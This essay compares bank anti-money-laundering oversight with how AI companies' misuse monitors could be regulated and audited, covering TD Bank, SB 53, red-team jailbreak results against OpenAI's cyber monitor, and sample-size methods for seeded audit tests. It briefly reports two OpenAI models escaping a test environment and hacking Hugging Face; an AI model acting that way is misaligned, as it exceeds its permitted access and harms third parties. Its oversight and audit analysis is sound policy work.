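The IAEA inspects the country that might divert material, whereas a bank regulator inspects a business whose customers might be criminals. In this important respect, banks are more like AI companies. A bank usually wants to obey the law, but screening costs it money and annoys honest customers.

The Bank Secrecy Act requires US banks to run an anti-money-laundering programme. Software screens transactions, staff investigate the alerts, and the bank reports suspicious activity to the government. Regulators don't require a bank to catch a fixed share of laundering, and nobody could calculate that share because the total amount of laundering is unknown.

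In August 2020, four federal agencies issued a joint statement on how they judge lapses. It accompanies *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks. The main point, according to the credit union regulator, NCUA (2020), is that isolated or technical violations generally do not lead to an enforcement action. The OCC also describes faults of intermediate severity, in which one component of the programme breaks the rules but the programme as a whole has not failed.

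| What examiners find | What usually follows |
|---|---|
| An isolated or technical violation | No enforcement action |
| A fault in one component, short of programme failure | The agency judges it on its own facts and may act |
| A failed programme, or a reported problem that the bank didn't correct | The statute requires a cease-and-desist order |

The components include internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. A fault in one component can still count as programme failure if it comes with something worse, such as complicit employees or a systematic failure to file reports.

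In April 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, proposed adding a similar distinction to its rules. FinCEN (2026) describes the aim as promoting "risk-based, reasonably designed programs". According to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts in the proposal that institutions can't detect every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse. FinCEN invited comments until 9 June.

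FinCEN's proposal separates establishing a programme from maintaining it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, enforcement against banks would concentrate on failures to establish one. A bank with a properly established programme would face action over its upkeep only after a "significant or systemic failure". McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* gives as examples processes that leave higher risks inadequately covered and data problems that seriously weaken the bank's ability to deal with risk. Other bank agencies, not including the Federal Reserve, made a parallel proposal. Mondaq reports that this proposal would require banks to implement their programmes "in all material respects".

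If regulators judged AI companies mainly on how they designed their screening programmes, they would miss many failures. Anthropic's contractor chats went unscreened because of a wrong setting, which could have happened even with excellent classifiers. Regulators would have to rely mostly on the exception for systemic failures, and a lapse of that length on whole platforms should fall within it.

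### TD Bank

In October 2024, TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme and to conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department found that the bank had intentionally excluded most cheques and all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers, an electronic form of payment, from its automated monitoring. From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank did not monitor about $18.3 trillion in transactions, or 92% of its transaction volume. If criminals had spread their money evenly across the bank's transactions, perfect monitoring of the remaining 8% could have caught only 8% of that money.

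The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which carries the government's full account, lists many signs of a failed programme:

- Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns about the monitoring.
- The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022.
- It launched new products, including the payment service Zelle, without making sure that its monitoring covered them.
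- More than $5 billion moved through accounts after the bank had decided to close them.
- Executives held the budget flat while profits and risks grew.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. One network gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and five employees conspired with another network. The bank agreed to pay about $1.89 billion and to accept an independent monitor for three years.

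The authorities judged the bank by what it knew and failed to do, so the repeated warnings matter more than the $670 million total. That total is less than 0.004% of the volume that went unmonitored, and a regulator who assessed known laundering as a share of the bank's business might have found little wrong.

The 92% figure measures coverage by dollar value. A large payroll transfer counts for far more than a small suspicious cheque, so the share of laundering that escaped screening could have been well above or below 92%. The same caution applies when an AI company reports the share of messages it screens.

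The case also shows a weakness in the test. According to the government's account, the programme had elements that "appeared adequate on paper". Examiners and auditors kept finding its deficiencies, but these lasted from 2014 to 2023 because nobody forced a repair. A "reasonably designed" standard therefore depends on someone making sure that known deficiencies are fixed.

### A bank-style test for AI

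A regulator applying this standard to a misuse monitor would not count one missed conversation as a violation. It would ask for:

- a written assessment of which kinds of misuse each model makes easier
- a record of which classifiers run on each product, and who is responsible for them
- independent tests, with dates for repairing the faults they find
- a check that screening works before a new product opens to users
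- rules for what happens after a flag, including how the company keeps banned users out

Under this approach, a classifier outage lasting an afternoon would probably be an isolated lapse, but weekly outages that the company did nothing about would point to a failed programme. The standard also covers flags that nobody acts on. The movement of money through accounts that TD Bank was closing closely resembles misuse by someone whose account an AI company has already banned.

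A company could have every item on the list and still run a monitor that catches only a fifth of what it should. A regulator could reduce this risk without setting one detection rate for the whole industry. It could require each company to measure its own rate, explain its method, and justify accepting the result.

Prosecutors could total TD Bank's unmonitored transactions years later because banks keep records even of payments they don't screen. Some AI services store almost nothing, so it would be harder to work out afterwards how much activity they had failed to monitor.

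A company could still count how many exchanges each product handles and how many of them its classifiers score, without keeping any of the text. A product with a million exchanges and no scores would stand out within a day, as the contractor platforms should have. A regulator could use these counts to calculate coverage, but not the detection rate.

### Publishing rules and keeping to them

The new AI laws require less than either older system. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all build on safety frameworks that the companies write themselves, as Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their promises.

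| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks; companies that sign the code also write and follow a framework |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity |
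| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Required detection rate | None | None | None |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person closely directs may fall outside it.

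None of these laws has a separate category for isolated violations, as the bank rules do. Severity matters mainly when an authority sets the fine. California scales its penalties by how serious the violation was, and the EU considers the violation's nature, gravity and duration. California's SB 53 also protects a company that makes a mistaken public statement about its risks, if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

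KQED notes that SB 53 requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. They must report misuse only after a catastrophic risk has caused harm. A company that discovered an eleven-month gap in its biology screening, and found no sign that anyone had used it, would not have to report the gap. The EU also defines a serious incident as one involving actual harm.

Even a real attack can fall outside the duty to disclose. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that no disclosure rule applied when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the company Hugging Face. The attack was not misuse by a person, but a duty that does not cover a completed attack will not cover most screening failures either. In August OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training.

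The EU code requires more detail after a serious incident. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a company has to report the timeline, the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. It must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must also look for incidents in press reports, research papers and outside databases, and give other people a clear way to report them. Published threat reports usually lack these dates and causes, so even a few incident reports would give regulators much better evidence of how long misuse runs before a company stops it.

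California's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million. A company with €20 billion in yearly turnover could face an EU fine of €600 million, and TD Bank paid almost $1.9 billion. Gallagher thinks $1 million does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions, which seems right if the company expects to pay only once. Losing customers and political trust after being found to have broken its own safety rules might hurt the company more than the fine.

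### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had broken SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project claimed that this rating triggered safeguards that OpenAI had not put in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Those safeguards concern models that deceive their developers or sabotage their work, rather than misuse by people, but a dispute over a promise about misuse monitoring would have proceeded the same way.

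OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, it admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". The company said it had always meant to require the safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

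The Midas Project answered that OpenAI couldn't prove this and should have clarified the wording before the release. OpenAI concedes in the card that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. The card also describes the model's results in simulated attacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", though a model can improve without reaching the level OpenAI had in mind.

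Several outsiders rejected the claim that the documents were ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote in a post on X, quoted in Nolan's article, that they did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that thezvi and the safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same view. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary that predates the dispute, may be better evidence. It lists safeguards of this kind for large-scale use inside the company as a consequence of High cyber capability, but qualifies this with "probably". An independent reader had therefore understood the rule much as the Midas Project did, though without full confidence.

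On this evidence, OpenAI's reading is weaker, mainly because the company explained the condition only in the document that accompanied the release. Whether OpenAI broke the law is a separate question, and California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so OpenAI could probably have added its autonomy condition openly and released the same model with the same safeguards.

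Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, considers a violation especially embarrassing because the law only requires a company to choose a plan, describe it honestly and follow it. The main limit of this test is that a company can't break a promise about how much misuse its monitor will catch if its framework doesn't contain one.

Companies also have a reason to avoid precise promises, because publishing a number lets anybody see when a company's actions conflict with it. Gallagher describes how xAI, the developer of Grok, said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Gallagher also accuses Anthropic of writing a thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping its more detailed policy voluntary.

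She proposes having somebody else write the standards, as in US accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules for companies under the supervision of a federal regulator. The policy analyst Dean Ball disagrees, arguing that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. An expert body would still have to decide what counts as a miss, but it could revise a detection standard faster than a legislature could, so Ball's objection is weaker against this arrangement than against a number written into law.

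### One monitor under each test

The misuse monitor that OpenAI built for GPT-5.3-Codex is a good case on which to try all this, because the company published a lot about it. Like the biology monitor for ChatGPT agent, it pairs a topical classifier with a reasoning monitor. OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. On deliberately difficult cases, the reasoning monitor did as follows:

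| | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Red teams spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the reasoning monitor and found six complete ones. In another 2,151 hours they found 132 confirmed misses. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release because of the red teams' jailbreaks and promised to fix them.

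A nuclear-style regulator couldn't pass or fail this monitor against a fixed goal, because the rates apply to single prompts and answers. OpenAI holds that serious cyber risk is best judged by whole operations or campaigns. The regulator would need to know how likely the monitor is to detect a campaign, and how soon.

A bank-style regulator would have more to examine. OpenAI assessed the risk, built layers of protection, paid people to attack them and recorded the remaining weaknesses, including banned users who return under new identities. Six jailbreaks found before release would count as evidence that the testing worked. The examiner would return six months later and ask which of them OpenAI had fixed. A list of known weaknesses is a sign of good management in the first year, but if the company ignores it for several more years, it starts to resemble the audit reports that TD Bank failed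 to act on.

Under SB 53, the regulator would ask whether OpenAI did what its framework promised. The framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's own advisory group found that its safeguards did so. The system card describes the 90% target as a setting OpenAI chose for this model. OpenAI had chosen 95% for the equivalent biology classifier in ChatGPT agent. SB 53 itself would not forbid OpenAI from choosing 80% for its next model if it reported that target honestly.

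## How can an outside auditor check a claimed detection rate?

When a company says it stops 90% of attempts to misuse its model, it is claiming that its monitor runs on all the traffic it should, that the monitor detects harmful exchanges at the stated rate, and that the company acts on the flags in time. An outside auditor can check the first claim with traffic counts, the second with test results, and the third with case records.

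The three shares multiply, so a company that does equally well on all of them needs about 96.5% on each to stop 90% of attempts.

### Comparing traffic served with traffic screened

To check coverage, the auditor compares the number of exchanges that each product served with the number that its classifiers scored. One day in the running example might look like this:

| Product | Exchanges served | Exchanges scored | Coverage |
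|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 6,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 100% |
| Direct access for software developers | 3,500,000 | 3,493,000 | 99.8% |
| Cloud partners | 450,000 | 450,000 | 100% |
| Contractor platform | 50,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 9,943,000 | 99.4% |

The breakdown shows that one platform has no screening at all, even though the total looks reassuring. The same fault caused Anthropic's eleven-month gap. The auditor should also ask where the 7,000 unscored exchanges in the second row came from. Scattered time-outs matter little, but if all the exchanges came from one customer, somebody may have exempted that customer without recording it.

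The auditor has to count the traffic served using a record that the screening team doesn't keep, such as customers' bills or the logs of the computers that run the model. The monitor's logs omit any exchange that never reached the monitor, so a count of traffic served taken from them would match the count of traffic screened even if some traffic had gone unscreened. The auditor can also use the computer logs to find a product that the company left off its list. If the machines generated 5 trillion tokens in a month and the listed products account for 4.8 trillion, the auditor should find out who received the other 0.2 trillion.

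Matching counts prove that a classifier scored each exchange, but blocking could still be off. The auditor therefore also checks which products have blocking or logging switched off, who can change those settings, who approved each exemption and when it expires. The auditor also needs the history of changes, because a company could correct a setting the day before the audit.

Written descriptions of the system can't replace these checks. In its report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum warns that documentation describes how safeguards are meant to work rather than how they work in practice. Running test cases daily on every platform would show whether blocking works.

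If a company has thousands of exempt accounts, the auditor can check a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen accounts all have a valid reason on file, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 95% of exempt accounts do.

### Three ways to test detection

The cheapest method is a secret test set. The auditor collects harmful and harmless cases that the company has never seen, then runs them through the monitor at the alarm threshold the company actually uses. The company can't train on the cases or pick a threshold to suit them, and the auditor can afford to test thousands of them. But the company might supply a copy of the monitor that differs from the live one, by mistake or on purpose. Running the cases on the company's computers also means they are no longer secret, so the next audit needs new ones.

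An auditor can use seeded tests to check the live system. Its testers open ordinary accounts, pay like other customers and make harmful-looking requests, without telling the people who run the monitor. Afterwards the auditor compares its list of tests with the company's list of flags.

The third method, reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic, is the only one based on real misuse. Because misuse is rare, a useful bound on the misses can take millions of clean samples. Few auditors could repeat that work, but they can check the company's review. The auditor draws the sample, so the company can't leave anything out, and has its own experts reread part of it. The auditor also plants known harmful cases in the reviewers' queue. If the reviewers spot all 59 planted cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 95% of cases like those.

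### How many seeded tests are enough

If a monitor detects a share *d* of harmful cases, it catches all of *n* independent tests with probability d^n. To support a claim of at least 95%, the auditor needs enough tests that a monitor below 95% would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all:

```
0.95^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4
```

If an auditor runs 59 tests without a miss, the result supports a detection rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence takes 299 tests without a miss.

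If the monitor misses one test, the auditor has to use the probability of at most one miss, which is d^n + n(1 − d)d^(n−1). At *d* = 0.95, this falls below 5% at 93 tests. More misses require more tests:

| Detection rate to support | Tests needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The auditor would have to run 998 tests without a miss to check the 99.7% rate that the company with incomplete coverage needed in an earlier example.

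Allowing a miss or two usually makes sense, because a good monitor can easily fail an audit that allows none. A monitor that detects 99% of misuse has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59 tests. With 124 tests and up to two misses allowed, it passes 87% of the time.

The auditor has to choose the number of tests and the number of misses allowed before starting. Suppose it runs 59 tests, sees one miss, and then adds 34 more to reach 93, passing the monitor if there are no further misses. A monitor with a detection rate of exactly 95% would then have a 7.5% chance of passing overall, rather than 5%.

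These numbers are for one rate. An auditor who wants separate rates for four kinds of misuse on five platforms needs 59 clean tests for each of the 20 combinations, or 1,180 in all. Spreading 59 tests across all traffic in proportion to volume would save money, but a platform with 0.5% of the traffic, like the contractor platform in the table, would have a 74% chance of getting no test.

The tests also have to use the same unit as the claim. If a company claims to catch 95% of people who pursue a weapons project over weeks, the auditor needs to run 59 such projects, each with many requests, rather than send 59 single messages. That could take a team of testers months.

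### Realistic and unrecognisable tests

The calculation applies to real misuse only if the test requests resemble it. A monitor that catches 99% of plain requests but only 40% of disguised ones has a 55% chance of catching every request in a test of 59 plain ones. If it does, the auditor would report a detection rate of at least 95%, although the true rate for real misuse could be far lower.

An auditor should report a rate for each type of request rather than one average. It can model its tests on confirmed cases of misuse, especially those that outsiders reported, and on attacks that red teams found. The tests should also differ from each other, because 59 rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 59.

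The company must not be able to recognise the tests either, or it could flag every one, however bad its monitor was. Even imperfect recognition would make the result unreliable. A monitor with a 70% detection rate has practically no chance of catching all 59 independent tests, but if the company recognised 95% of them and flagged those, the chance would rise to 41%.

Staff who know that an audit is under way may read flags more carefully that month, even with no intent to deceive, so the measured detection rate may be higher than usual. An auditor can reduce this problem by spreading tests over a year and using testers with separate accounts, payment details and writing styles.

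Somebody at the company probably has to know about the tests, or the company might report a tester to the police. The auditor could give a sealed list of test accounts to a board member or an outside lawyer, who would open it only in an emergency. The sealed list would also stop the auditor from quietly dropping tests after seeing the results.

### Following flags to their outcome

To check the company's response, an auditor picks flags and traces what happened to each. A random sample of 59 flags would be nearly useless here, because almost all flags are false alarms.

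The auditor should instead start from cases that the company confirmed as misuse, about 270 a month in the running example. It should pick 59 of these at random and record the times of the first harmful exchange, the flag, the review and the final decision. If the company met its deadline in all 59, it probably does so in at least 95% of such cases.

A response deadline is more informative than an average response time, because a company that typically responds in two hours could still leave a tenth of its cases waiting for a month. The right deadline depends on how quickly someone could cause the harm.

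Confirmed cases leave out misuse that the system flagged but a reviewer wrongly dismissed. Planted cases can show how often reviewers make this mistake. A ban may also fail to keep a user out, as OpenAI's did in the Tumbler Ridge case. To check for this, the auditor should have a tester whose account the company has banned try to open another.

A seeded project can test coverage, detection and action together. If the company stops 29 of 29 such projects in time, the auditor can be 95% confident that it stops at least 90% of projects like them. Testing each part separately would take at least 86 tests per part without a failure, because each part has to reach 96.5% for all three together to reach 90%. If the company fails the combined test, the auditor still needs the counts and case records to find out why.

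### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who relies on the company for every count and record can't rule out that somebody altered them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
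| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, a secret test set that the company runs on its own copy of the monitor probably gives AAL-1 assurance about detection. Reconciling traffic counts with bills and computer logs requires the wider access of AAL-2. Proving that nobody had falsified those logs would require AAL-4.

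Unlike most checks, seeded tests require little trust in the company, because testers can see whether the system blocked an answer. But they can't see whether an offline monitor flagged the conversation later, so the auditor still needs the company's list of flags. Testers also need permission, since a company could otherwise ban them or sue them for breaking its terms. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established practice.

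The paper finds that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Readers often can't tell under what conditions an evaluation took place, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. Developers that grant deeper access usually do so through private contracts, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

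Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. This matters for detection rates because fifty-nine clean tests in March are weak evidence about a monitor the company retrained in April. They therefore recommend combining periodic deep assessments with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, including configuration.

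### What outside testers have checked

Outside testers have mostly measured what models can do and how hard it is to get past their safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work:

- Independent evaluations, in which outsiders use their own methods. For GPT-5, these included METR's measurement of how long a task the model can complete and a virology test by SecureBio. Some groups tested models with and without safeguards.
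- Reviews of OpenAI's methods. Before it released its open model gpt-oss, outsiders examined how the company had estimated the worst a malicious user could do by retraining it.
- Trials by subject experts, who tried their own biology scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing and judged how much it would help a novice.

This work helps estimate the risk used to set a detection target, but none of it involved comparing the traffic served with the traffic screened or tracing flags to their outcomes.

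Government institutes have come closer to testing detection. The UK AI Security Institute has run timed searches for universal jailbreaks, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has assessed the safeguards on Fable 5. Neither effort shows how many ordinary cases a monitor catches or whether the monitor runs on every platform.

SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra is nearer to a detection rate, but it measured the whole system rather than the monitor alone.

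The shortage of qualified testers partly explains these gaps. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

### The case for internal audit

A company's own auditors can do some of this work more easily than outsiders. Banks and listed companies typically have an internal audit team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers need such a team because outside evaluations concentrate on narrow technical claims. The researchers found little evidence that anyone checks controls across the whole company.

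They distinguish three levels of audit:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether classifiers reliably block harmful answers | Quickly, as jailbreaks and models change |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly |
| Governance | Who can approve a release, raise an alarm or override a control | Slowest |

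An unscreened platform is a system-level fault. Gomez and colleagues value system-level audits because these audits examine live operations rather than controlled tests, and check whether the logs capture the interactions they should. System-level audits also require fewer AI specialists, since people who audit ordinary computer systems already have most of the skills.

The paper describes advantages of a mixed team, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. Insiders can handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists add expertise and some independence. For a misuse monitor, such a team could compare traffic counts every day and run seeded tests all year. An outside auditor could then repeat a sample of the team's work.

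Internal auditors still depend on their employer, and reporting a fault doesn't fix it, as the TD Bank case showed. An outside auditor should therefore ask for every internal audit report on the monitor and check how long each fault took to fix.

### Secrecy, dangerous material and pay

A company has good reason to keep its thresholds and missed cases secret in an audit, because they would help people evade the monitor. But an auditor could publish the detection rate, the margin of error, the number and type of tests, the dates and any platforms left out of the audit without helping them much.

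Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when the company also controls publication. OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Its sample contract treats the assessor's own results as confidential. OpenAI has let several groups publish under these terms and may never have suppressed a bad result, but readers can't check. Selective publication can make a monitor look much better than it is. A monitor with a detection rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing a 59-test audit. If a company commissioned ten such audits, it would have a 39% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. Announcing each audit before it starts would prevent this.

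Test material for the worst harms is hazardous. To test a biology monitor, an auditor needs realistic requests for help with a weapon, and every request the monitor misses may produce a dangerous answer. Milder requests are safer, but the monitor may be right to allow them. The auditor could give the work to a small team with security clearance that asks only for information it already has. Government institutes are better able to do this than most private auditors, though their staff can't test every product every month.

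Auditors also have a reason to please a company that pays them. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. An auditor may still hope for another contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, standardizing contract terms, requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgently looking for other ways to pay auditors. They also propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors, which would use government-approved standards and could withdraw accreditation.

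### Customers whose data the developer can't read

Some businesses won't let an AI company keep their conversations, which makes it hard to detect a project spread over many requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from customers that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can read these conversations only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each time they do. An auditor could use that log to check when staff opened each flagged case.

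Many regulated businesses couldn't accept the retention rule, so Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers. The public beta opened on 23 November 2026. Under EFS, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer still has to keep them for 30 days, and that software run by the cloud service occasionally scans them for signs of sophisticated attacks.

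When the software finds something, it creates a record that Anthropic calls a "Safety Case", which is unrelated to the structured argument of the same name. The record identifies the kind of harm and the flagged transcripts but contains no prompts or answers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). The customer's security team investigates and reports back. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the team has seven calendar days to respond. Anthropic receives an alert but can't read the conversation.

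The three-part audit still works under EFS, with different people supplying the evidence:

| Part | What an auditor can still do | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Compare counts of requests and scans, which contain no customer text | On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and may hold the counts |
| Detection | Run seeded tests from an EFS account that the auditor or a willing customer controls | Anthropic can't sample unflagged conversations to look for misses |
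| Action | Time the customer's response to each alert | Anthropic depends on the customer's account of what happened |

An auditor needs to check coverage with particular care because EFS does not apply to everything a customer can do with Claude. Abdullahi's list of exclusions includes uploaded files, batch job results and sessions of Anthropic's managed agents. The auditor would have to ask how Anthropic screens each of these. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no retention until EFS was ready. The same announcement argues that it is "not sufficient" to check each interaction separately and then discard it, so Anthropic knowingly accepted weaker monitoring of those customers during that period.

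Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that in September Anthropic did not say how long a period its software analyses at once. If the period is a week, the software could miss a pattern that takes a month to appear, even though the customer still has the data. Some seeded projects should therefore run for several weeks.

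The arrangement works well against stolen credentials, because the customer is the victim and wants to stop the thief. It is much weaker if the customer is misusing the model, or if the culprit works on the team that receives the alerts. An auditor can't measure how often either happens from Anthropic's records. Anthropic could reduce the risk by requiring an independent reviewer for the most serious alerts, but many customers chose EFS to keep outsiders away from their data. Customers may also find flags hard to review. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that EFS stores the safety data in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly.

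OpenAI is testing a stricter approach that Metz describes as private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the company's technology processes them. Any monitor would then have to run inside the protected system, and an auditor would have to verify the monitor's code and rely even more on seeded tests.

### Laws and accords on audits

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later.

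The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses several of the obstacles above. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The bill's text before final passage set a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping the audit and up to $3 million for later violations.

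The audit covers compliance with the law, which, like California's, mainly requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If the framework contains no detection rate, the auditor can approve a monitor without measuring its detection rate. But the law also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, so a competent auditor would still have good grounds to ask for traffic counts.

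Neither California nor New York required audits in July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some legal protection, and the state's AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence comes closer to an audit of detection. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and each company agreed to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An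 internal team must check the same things, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards.

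The phrase "as intended" also lets each company define success. A monitor designed to catch half of all misuse would be operating as intended if it caught half. The phrase would mean much more if each company had to state its intended coverage, detection rate and response time before the audit began.
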